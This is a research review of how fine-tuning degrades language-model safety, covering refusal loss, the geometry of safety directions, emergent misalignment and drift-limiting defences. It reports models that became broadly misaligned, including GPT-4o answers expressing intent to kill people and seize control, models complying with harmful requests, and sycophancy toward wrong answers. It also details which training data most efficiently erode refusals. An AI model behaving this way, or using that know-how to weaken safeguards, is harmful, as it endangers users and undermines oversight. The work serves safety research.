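The researchers measured how much the model's outputs changed on the new task, so a developer could track this change without testing every old skill. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly, though its direction may be more informative. Forward KL rises when the model becomes less likely to give answers that used to be common, so it makes sense that it predicts forgetting, but it does so only slightly better than reverse KL.

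One further test supports distance from the original network as the cause of forgetting. SFT on labels calculated to be correct and as close as possible to the original network's own outputs caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT can therefore preserve more than RL does if its target is close enough to those outputs.

The $R^2$ of 0.96 applies only to the image network; the same kind of curve gave 0.71 for language models. Chen and colleagues found a still weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and average loss across models, methods and tasks, so a straight line explains only 27 per cent of the variance. In two of their runs, the model with the much higher forward KL lost less. Llama-3.2-1B reached a forward KL of 70.6 after RL on Countdown and lost nothing elsewhere, while Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 3.0 after SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions and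 lost 14 points.

Pooling the tasks probably explains part of this, because Countdown produced much larger divergences than the other tasks under every method. But even within a task, more drift doesn't always mean more forgetting. On knowledge questions, Llama-3.2-1B drifted further when it trained on another model's answers than on its own (48.4 against 39.3) but forgot less (losing 28.9 points against 34.6). KL can therefore help compare similar runs on one task, but there is no single value below which forgetting stays small.

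Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models on common sense, truthfulness, knowledge, instruction-following and coding, but not on harmful requests, so their results may not apply to refusals. KL divergence measured on mathematics problems might not reflect a change that appears only when a user asks for something dangerous.

### Counting the refusals

Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then gave the model 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether it refused. The figures for the fine-tuned model are averages over five runs.

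| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary SFT | 81.0% | 7.3% | 68.4% |
| Final answer weighted equally with the reasoning | 85.7% | 10.2% | 67.4% |
| Final answer weighted more than the reasoning | 89.2% | 11.3% | 64.8% |

Ordinary SFT cut the model's odds of refusal about fivefold on harmful prompts and threefold on harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates narrowed only from 75.7 to 73.7 percentage points, so the model seems to have become less likely to refuse in general while losing only a little of its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The drop in refusals of harmless prompts was an improvement for users with innocent questions.

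The lower rows of the table suggest that part of the loss of refusals probably came from imitating the wording of the solutions, which the model mostly didn't need for accuracy. Ordinary SFT weights every token equally, and the final answer makes up only 5 per cent of the tokens in a GSM8K solution. When Heimann and Jacob gave the final answer as much total weight as the reasoning before it, the model kept about a third of the refusals it would otherwise have lost, with almost the same accuracy. Weighting the answer even more heavily preserved more refusals but reduced accuracy.

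The effect also depends on the model and the dataset. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8 per cent of harmful prompts after the same training on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, but only 49.6 per cent after training on Alpaca. Alpaca covers a wide range of everyday requests, so it may teach a more general habit of answering than GSM8K does.

### Harmless answers to requests the model would refuse

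Even that result for Alpaca varies between studies. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on a cleaned version of Alpaca. Its answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, then had an average harmfulness score of 1.04, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. The two studies also used different training settings and test prompts, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

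Wang and colleagues argue that the danger depends more on how the model would have responded to the training examples than on whether the examples are harmful. If a model tends to refuse a harmless request, perhaps because the wording resembles a harmful one, then training it on a helpful answer replaces a refusal with compliance. That compliance can spread to requests the model should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.13 on AdvBench after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, 2.82 after harmless examples that it had often refused, and 4.64 after openly harmful examples. The order was the same for all three models and all three sets of harmful requests. An automatic content filter flagged none of the harmless examples that the model had often refused.

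A simple model shows why the initial refusal rate should matter. Let one shared score $a$ raise or lower the log-odds of refusal on every prompt. When a training example shows an answer instead of a refusal, the part of the loss that depends on $a$ is $-\log(1-P_{\text{refuse}})$, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\bigl[-\log(1-P_{\text{refuse}})\bigr] = P_{\text{refuse}}$$

An example therefore pushes the shared score down in proportion to how often the model currently refuses its request. A request the model refuses 88 per cent of the time pushes about 30 times as hard as one it refuses 3 per cent of the time.

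In an experiment that fits this explanation well, researchers made four sets of 100 harmless examples. The sets had the same answers but differed in how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the requests before training.

| Requests refused before training | Harmfulness on AdvBench after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The model scored 1.01 before any fine-tuning. Each row comes from a single run, so the overall trend is more reliable than the exact steps.

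A real model can fit such examples without lowering one shared score. Another experiment used two training sets with the same answers. Before training, the model refused 94 per cent of the requests in the first set and 91 per cent in the second. After training on the first set, it answered 5 per cent of harmful requests without any refusal phrase. After training on the second set instead, it answered 69 per cent that way. A narrow surface cue distinguished the requests in the first set, so the model could learn to ignore that cue and otherwise refuse as before. The second set had no such cue, and the model became less likely to refuse in general.

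This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that drift on the new task determines forgetting, since both datasets required a similar change on the training prompts. The comparison is indirect because Wang and colleagues measured refusal rates rather than KL divergence. Still, it suggests that how far a change spreads beyond the training prompts can matter more than its size on those prompts.

The damage was also much narrower than the forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. The model refused 3.0 per cent of ordinary instructions before training on the harmless examples that weakened its refusals, and 3.5 per cent afterwards. This supports the second explanation, in which learning to help conflicts directly with refusing. The effect is also a practical concern, because a developer who wants to correct needless refusals would naturally collect examples of this kind.

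### Refusals that all look alike

How a model learned to refuse may also affect how long its refusals last. Refusals tend to begin in very similar ways, which helped them win majority votes and should protect them when a distribution sharpens. But *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* argues that this similarity makes them fragile under further training, because the model has attached a stock phrase to anything that looks harmful, and the phrase has little connection to how it otherwise writes.

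Models learned a fixed refusal much as they learned any other fixed sentence. They picked up a stock refusal and an unrelated sentence equally fast, reproducing either almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even on harmful prompts they hadn't seen. Both also produced large gradients in the model's output layer at the start of training, of size 59 and 54. Safe answers written for the particular request produced a gradient of only 7, because they were already close to what the model might say.

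The main test trained three pretrained models first on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, then on 10,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. The safe answers were stock refusals, a chat model's usual refusals, or explanations of what was wrong with the request. The table gives the harmful-response rate on AdvBench before and after the Alpaca stage.

| Model | Stock refusals | Usual refusals | Explanations |
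|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 47% → 64% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 18% → 73% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 38% → 69% | 35% → 61% |

Models trained on explanations ended with the lowest rate in every row, partly because they started lower. Their rate rose less than that of models trained on stock refusals for Mistral and Llama, but slightly more for Qwen. Every kind of safe answer lost much of its effect.

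The advantage of explanations was clearer when Llama-3-8B was trained further on GSM8K instead. With stock refusals, its refusal rate fell from 60.6 to 16.2 per cent. With explanations, it fell from 67.7 to 34.2 per cent, so the model kept half of its refusals instead of about a quarter.

It is harder to say which feature of the explanations helped. They were longer and more varied than stock refusals, and closer to the model's normal writing. The paper measured this closeness by perplexity, which is higher when the original model assigns lower probability to the words in a text. Within each pairing of model and dataset, higher perplexity went with a larger loss of safety, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. When all the pairings were combined, the correlation was only 0.28.

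The same experiments give mixed support to the idea that refusals fail because they are shallow. In some versions, the data extended safety training deeper into the answer. With stock refusals, Mistral's harmful-response rate still rose from 16 to 85 per cent. Llama's rose only from 77 to 82 per cent, but it already refused few harmful requests. The paper concludes that deeper training helps safety last but somewhat reduces initial safety.

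The loss of refusals may depend as much on how thoroughly a model learned to refuse, and on how long the later training lasts, as on the new data. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept nearly all its refusals, while Llama-3-8B kept a half or a quarter of them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had been through Meta's full safety training and was then fine-tuned on 2,000 problems for one pass. Llama-3-8B had learned to refuse from only 1,000 harmful requests and was then fine-tuned on 7,473 problems for three passes. In fine-tuning on Alpaca, the first small batch of examples changed harmfulness little. Harmfulness rose fastest at intermediate amounts and levelled off towards 10,000 examples. A safety test after a brief fine-tuning run could therefore miss most of the loss that a longer run on the same data would cause.

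## Can the dangerous directions be found inside the model?

The size of a change on the training prompts doesn't show how far it will spread, so some researchers look inside the model, where "direction" has its literal geometric meaning. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, can be treated as a point in a space, and each training step moves that point in some direction. Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, form a point in a smaller space at each layer, where a direction can correspond to a concept such as harm. If safety depends on only a few such directions, training could avoid them and change everything else.

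### Why the hope seems reasonable

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in the activations of 13 open models. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recount in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from an experiment on weights. Deleting a particular 3 per cent of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while deleting a random 3 per cent had almost no effect.

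Training on an unrelated task often weakens refusals, even though high-dimensional geometry gives reason to expect that it would miss the safety directions almost completely. If safety depends on $d$ directions out of $n$, a random update has on average only a share $d/n$ of its squared length in them. For 1,000 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, that share is one part in 8 million.

### How training could bend towards them

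Springer and colleagues explain the conflict by curvature. They measure safety by how likely a model is to give a set of ideal answers, and assume that the starting model matches the ideal exactly. The loss of safety is then the forward KL from the starting model, averaged over safety prompts. For a small change in weights $\Delta\theta$, it is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

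where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly a small step in each direction changes the answers. A step in a flat direction costs almost nothing. In a sharp direction, a step twice as long costs four times as much.

Their account needs three conditions:

1. Safety is sensitive to only a few sharp directions.
2. The first fine-tuning step is nearly at right angles to all of them.
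3. As the weights move, the slope of the task's loss changes, so that later steps point partly towards the sharp directions.

A toy example with two weights shows how this works. Weight $w$ helps with the task, safety depends on weight $s$, and both start at zero. The task loss is $-w + cws$. At the start, only $w$ matters for the task, so training raises $w$ and leaves $s$ alone. Once $w$ has grown, lowering $s$ also reduces the task loss. After a short training time $t$, $w$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $-ct^2/2$. If $\lambda$ is the sharpness of the safety direction, the loss of safety is

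$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4$$

Springer and colleagues prove that, when the three conditions hold, safety loss early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16, while progress on the task roughly doubles. Fourth-power growth starts very slowly, so a check after a few steps would show little loss. If the first step already pointed towards a sharp direction, the loss would grow with the square of time and show up sooner.

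In the toy example, a developer could prevent the damage by holding $s$ at zero throughout training. Correcting only the first step would not help, because that step was already safe. Real models are harder to protect because the sharp directions can turn as the weights change, so a defence would have to keep finding them.

The evidence supports parts of this theory. When Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers, a few directions did dominate. They then calculated an overlap score, $\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$, for finished fine-tuning runs. When training had changed all the weights, the score mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from those that didn't, although it missed one set of damaging Alpaca examples. It didn't clearly separate them for LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on to the weights. The score measures where training ended up,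 so it can't show whether curvature bent the path training took. No experiment measured the curvature in the third condition or tested the fourth power.

Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under their conditions, but their results vary widely. After LoRA training on 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B's went from 1.11 to 1.10. They also assume a perfect starting model, so every move along a sharp direction counts as a loss. Real models sometimes answer harmful requests, so a move along the same direction could make them safer.

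### Directions that matter for everything

Avoiding the sharp directions would be a good defence only if they mattered mainly for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions of greatest change. They then trained the models further and kept only the part of the new update along those directions.

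When a model was further trained on mathematics, keeping the part of the update along the supposed safety directions preserved more of the new skill than keeping an equally large part along random directions. When the training was on harmful answers, keeping that part also preserved more of the harm. These directions appear to be ones in which any training has a large effect. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were harmful, and the researchers removed the part of the update along the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but mathematics accuracy fell faster.

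This counts against one way of finding safety directions in weights, and a better method might still separate them. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, report more success with activations. Penalising changes along several refusal directions kept harmful-response rates close to the original model's while the model learned new tasks. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and found that its refusal directions rotated as harmful answers became more common. But those examples taught harmful answers directly, so the two changes may have happened together without one causing the other.

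### Recognising harm without refusing

If some directions are dangerous, the choice of training examples should matter. An example conflicts with safety if it pushes the weights in much the same direction as openly harmful examples do, and several researchers have attributed the loss of refusals to a few such examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or for least conflict under one of two rankings. The table gives the harmful-response rates after this training. The rates before it were 6 per cent for the standard model and zero for the others.

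| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 76% | 53% | 67% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83% | 54% | 62% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63% | 55% | 71% |

Guo and colleagues describe the damage from random, most-conflicting and least-conflicting examples as comparable, but choosing the least-conflicting examples lowered the harmful-response rate in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 percentage points. Even so, that choice never came close to preserving safety. This fits the claim that training can damage safety even when its first steps look harmless, though it doesn't show that curvature is the reason.

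Guo and colleagues argue instead that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. To test this, they converted the activations at each layer into word scores, as if the model had to answer at that point. In the fine-tuned model, scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

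They also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one, a technique called activation patching. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9 per cent of the safe model's preference for refusal. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because that state already contains the result of all earlier computation and the model only has to convert it into words. Copying at earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the damaged model's later layers overrode the copied activations. However, the researchers patched only one position in the text, so the later layers could still read damaged activations from the other positions.

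Their third piece of evidence is that sharpness for refusals increased 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Some of this increase may be an effect of lost refusals, because the calculation uses the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, which grows as the refusal becomes less likely. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 99 to 90 per cent, the squared gradient with respect to that token's score rises a hundredfold. This wouldn't explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the location of the change is better evidence than its size.

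The damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was also easy to repair, as ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to zero. Testing outputs alone would have shown that the model had stopped refusing, but not whether it had lost the ability to recognise harm or had only stopped acting on it. The quick repair suggests that the model could still recognise harm, but this evidence is weak because models also learn stock refusals quickly from scratch.

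### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A model can also become harmful when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad answer leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a goal of taking over the world. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

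Giving harmful answers to innocent questions is different from no longer refusing harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice until it gave such answers, but found no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests.

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, by Soligo and colleagues (2026), explains the spread by what is easiest to learn. A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice in general or only about money. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues used measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach. This makes sense because both solutions fit the training data, which has no examples on other subjects to teach the model to limit its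 bad advice to money. The shared refusal score in the previous section's simple model works the same way.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. When two runs fit the training data equally well, neither stayed much better aligned elsewhere. This was a fairly weak search, though, because changing the schedule doesn't reward narrowness. Their other experiments suggest that the training answers need not be bad to cause broad misalignment. Human-written answers to chemistry questions caused it whether readers had upvoted or downvoted them, though the downvoted answers caused more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reason narrow data have such broad effects is still contested.

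### The task first, the misbehaviour later

Schreiber and Goldstein studied when the misbehaviour appears, using GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two copies completed 240 unfinished sentences. This comparison controls for any damage that training on code in general might do. They later trained 12 models on reckless medical advice.

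| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Open models affected | 2 of 12 in both runs, 3 more in one | 12 of 12 |
| Share of the task learned before misalignment appeared | 93% | 39% |
| Correlation with model size | 0.67 | 0.90 |

When a model was trained on insecure code, a developer could usually stop after it had learned the task but before it misbehaved elsewhere. With reckless medical advice, stopping before the misbehavior always meant losing more than a tenth of the model's performance on the task. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, since reckless medical advice is already close to their test's questions about harm.

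The delay with insecure code resembles the fourth-power law, under which only a sixteenth of the final damage would have occurred halfway through training, but it doesn't test that law. The last safe point ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40. A point counted as safe if the difference between the two copies wasn't statistically significant, so smaller changes may have started earlier.

The correlation with size comes mostly from a few very large models. For insecure code, the only open models affected in both runs had more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who first tests a dataset on a small model could therefore find no problem and then see one in the large model. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default removed about three quarters of the misalignment while preserving 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

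### Is there one direction for misbehaviour?

If broad misalignment always used the same direction, developers could watch for it or remove it. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different bad datasets had very similar misalignment directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the datasets. They measured it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code.

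Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, while removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

Activations were more useful for predicting where the misbehaviour would spread. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The model's answers to closer prompts tended to become more harmful after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest, so predictions for single prompts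 would probably be less accurate. A developer could still use this distance before training to decide which prompts to test, whereas KL divergence on the training task can't be used for this.

The method works poorly for small changes in wording. Adding one or a few random tokens to a question could make the answers much more or less harmful, and distance from the training data predicted almost none of this variation. A direction fitted to the scores of an already misaligned model predicted it better, but that direction can only be fitted after the training that caused the misalignment.

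Signs of misalignment in the weights can also be misleading. Earlier work had reported that the weights change direction sharply during training as misalignment sets in. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn when they first trained their model on bad financial advice, but not when they then reversed the misbehaviour with good advice. The reversal seemed quick and lasting at first, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, another round of bad advice could bring the misbehaviour back.

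### Keeping the refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether preserving the refusal direction keeps a model safe. They calculated this direction as a model's average activations on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. They then trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. In some runs, they also used 500 safety prompts to train the model to give suitable answers (supervised replay), to match the original model's token scores (distillation), or both. The table compares the final refusal direction with the original one.

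| Training | Mistral: similarity to original direction | Mistral: harmful responses | Llama: similarity to original direction | Llama: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 52.1% | 1 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Tasks and both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

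For Mistral, training on the tasks alone rotated the refusal direction by nearly the same amount as training with supervised replay, but the model gave harmful answers 70 per cent of the time after the first and 1 per cent after the second. Distillation left the direction almost unchanged, but it also preserved most of the original model's harmful answers. As with limits on KL, keeping a model close to its starting point does not make it safer than it was at the start.

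The direction shows how a model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not how strong that signal must be before the model refuses. Training can lower this threshold without changing the direction. A lower threshold can also make a model refuse too often. After supervised replay, Mistral refused 66 per cent of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 13 per cent.

Removing the direction can test whether a model still uses it, which measuring its angle can't do. In the original Llama model, removal eliminated 69 per cent of refusals. After distillation it eliminated 71 per cent, and after supervised replay only 6 per cent. The model trained with supervised replay was evidently refusing in a way that the extracted direction no longer captured, though the test used one layer and 60 prompts, and a direction at another layer might have captured it. The version of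 Llama with the most worrying angle gave the fewest harmful answers, so the angle alone would have misled a developer about safety.

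## Which limits on drift have protected safety in tests?

An unchanged refusal direction doesn't guarantee safe answers, so most defences instead keep the model's output probabilities, activations or weights close to the original's, or add safe answers to the training data. The developer's choice of which prompts to apply the defence to accounts for much of the difference between good and bad results.

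Emergent misalignment, where narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, is a demanding test for defences. One could prevent it by stopping the model from learning anything, so researchers check that the model still learns the narrow behaviour, even though that behaviour is also bad.

### Limiting drift on the training data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. An automatic judge then scored the models' answers to general questions.

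The KL penalty compares the model with the original on the same examples the customer supplies. LDIFS, a feature-space penalty, limits the distance between the two models' activations. With persona vectors, the trainer adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, so training shifts the weights less toward that trait. Interleaving mixes in harmless instructions with good answers, equal to 5 per cent of the training data in this test. A refined version selects the examples whose probabilities differ most between an aligned and a misaligned model, and drops refusals.

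The researchers also tested whether each defence blocked harmless learning. In one task, plus and times signs swapped meanings, so 4 + 2 equalled 8. The first two columns of results in the table are averages over the four bad datasets, and each underlying score comes from a single run.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers on the trained subject | Swapped arithmetic solved |
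|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment, but it also nearly halved what the model learned from the bad data and stopped it from learning swapped arithmetic. Interleaving had neither problem. Its main drawback was incoherence, which grew as the researchers added more unselected examples.

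LDIFS had almost no effect, even when the researchers raised its weight a hundredfold. The penalty was probably too weak to constrain the model at any setting they tried, so this result is weak evidence about feature-space limits in general. An early version of the paper also tested SafeLoRA, which projects weight updates onto the difference between a model's weights before and after instruction training. It didn't prevent broad misalignment either.

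The cost of the KL penalty depended on the dataset as well as on its weight.

| KL weight | Insecure code: misaligned elsewhere | Insecure code: task learned | Medical: misaligned elsewhere | Medical: task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.5% | 0% | 6.6% |

For insecure code, a weight of 0.03 removed most of the misalignment with almost no drawbacks, but no weight did this for medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar contrast when they stopped training early.

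### Why the penalty blocked harmless learning

A KL penalty depends on how far the output distribution moves, whatever the reason, and broad misalignment seems to move it a long way. The forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier account of the work by Soligo and colleagues, compares models that learned to give bad advice in general with models that learned to give it only about medicine. The broadly misaligned models had about twice the KL divergence from the original model, even on medical questions, so a penalty calculated only on medical examples still favours the narrow solution.

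Swapped arithmetic also requires a large move, for a reason unrelated to safety. Suppose the original model answers 4 + 2 with 6 almost every time, and with 8 once in 10,000 times. Raising the probability of 8 to 99 per cent adds about 9 nats of reverse KL on that one token. Bad medical advice, by contrast, can share most of its vocabulary and grammar with good advice, so fewer of its tokens need to change that much.

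This explains why the task was hard to learn, but perhaps not why the model failed completely. If the trainer averaged the penalty and the ordinary training loss over the same tokens, then at a weight of 0.1 the change would add 0.9 to the total loss through the penalty and reduce the ordinary loss by about 9.2. Learning the task should still have lowered the total, so the penalty was probably stronger in practice than its weight suggests.

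Swapped arithmetic contradicts answers the model gives with high confidence, but a task that is merely unfamiliar doesn't necessarily cause the same trouble. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that was mostly unfamiliar to it. Its score rose from zero to 41.6 per cent without a defence and to 44.6 per cent with the KL penalty. The answers were passages copied from a text, so the model may have needed to learn little more than the required format.

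In a small RL experiment, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent. Interleaving did not reduce this gain. A KL weight of 0.1 lowered the final accuracy only to 87.7 per cent, but a weight of 1 lowered it to 61.3, below its starting point. Persona vectors at the strength used above lowered it to 38.3, probably because the model had to generate its practice answers with the evil direction switched on.

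Kaczér and colleagues recommend interleaving selected examples with the training data. Choosing the examples takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, and a provider can reuse them across many training runs. But larger models may need more examples. In Qwen2.5-32B, 4.5 per cent of general answers were misaligned with 5 per cent selected data, compared with 2.8 per cent under the KL penalty. Raising the share of selected data to 50 per cent reduced the misaligned answers to 0.3 per cent.

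### Limiting drift on other prompts

The KL penalty can be calculated on data separate from the training task. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice while calculating the penalty on about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model could change freely on medical questions as long as its outputs on the separate set stayed close to the original model's.

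They compared seven methods:

- mixing the safe answers into the training data, with or without extra weight
- the KL penalty on the safe answers
- keeping the model's internal representations of those answers constant
- removing the part of each training step that pointed along the gradient of the safe answers
- SafeLoRA
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers
- O-LoRA, which learns the task and the safe answers in separate directions of weight space

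Every method involved a trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. Simply mixing in the safe answers slightly reduced general alignment. Giving those answers more weight improved alignment but reduced task performance.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports results from a similar design. Without a penalty, the model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples as parallel questions on other subjects, such as finance, and penalised KL divergence only on those. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. In the previous experiment, penalising drift on the training data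 reduced what the model learned about medicine by almost a third. The models and datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that much of that reduction came from penalising drift where the task required it.

It is less clear why mixing in safe answers worked for Kaczér and colleagues but not for the other two groups. The amount of data can't explain it, because 5 per cent of 5,400 examples is about 270, close to the number Azarbal and colleagues used. But the standards for misalignment differed. One group counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment, and the other if it scored below 80. The kind of data also mattered, because Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more diverse safety dataset.

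A commenter on their post asked why a KL penalty should beat mixing by so much, since training on answers sampled from the original model also pulls the new model towards it. One difference is that a sampled answer provides only one token at each step, while the penalty compares the two models' whole next-token distributions, so each example gives much more information. Kaczér and colleagues tested mixing with answers written by the original model. On Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment was about 5 per cent, the same as with ordinary interleaved answers, but incoherent answers fell from 7.4 to 1.8 per cent.

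### How far the protection reaches

Limiting drift on a chosen set of prompts can fail to protect safety on prompts unlike them. In their second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, users proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation; none proposed a wrong one. The model became better at mathematics but also sycophantic, confirming wrong answers even when it could give the right ones. The researchers tried to prevent this with examples in which the assistant corrected false claims about capital cities. KL penalties and limits on internal representations helped somewhat, and removing the conflicting part of each training step gave the best trade-off, though results varied widely between runs. Only corrections about divisors, not more distant examples, prevented sycophancy on the divisor problems themselves.

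In a toy experiment, a model learned to assign colours to points depending on an accompanying word. The researchers then reversed the colours for words describing positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero. When they added examples with one food word, for instance, the model got that word right but not other foods. Adding five words from one category helped more and also improved accuracy on other categories. Negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to positive emotions, were the hardest to protect.

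The right strength for a penalty can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) examines Llama2-7b under one fixed penalty for safe and unsafe prompts. The penalty was too strong against refusals of safe prompts and too weak where the model should refuse. The paper's alternative sets a separate constraint for each training example. The resulting model refused 99.8 per cent of unsafe requests at a KL divergence of 0.15 from its starting point, and won 45.0 per cent of comparisons with the original on ordinary instructions. A version of DPO designed for safety drifted about 18 times as far, to a KL of 2.69, yet only 78.6 per cent of its answers were harmless and it won 15.7 per cent of comparisons.

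*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses an even more selective limit. During fine-tuning, its KL penalty concentrates on the tokens most important to safety behaviour, so the rest of each answer can change more freely.

### Why protection fades when the penalty stops

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a KL penalty kept the model's misalignment narrow, but only during the training that used it. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on bad medical advice, the model became broadly misaligned again. The broad solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one, needed a smaller change in weights, and lost less accuracy when they added noise to the weights.

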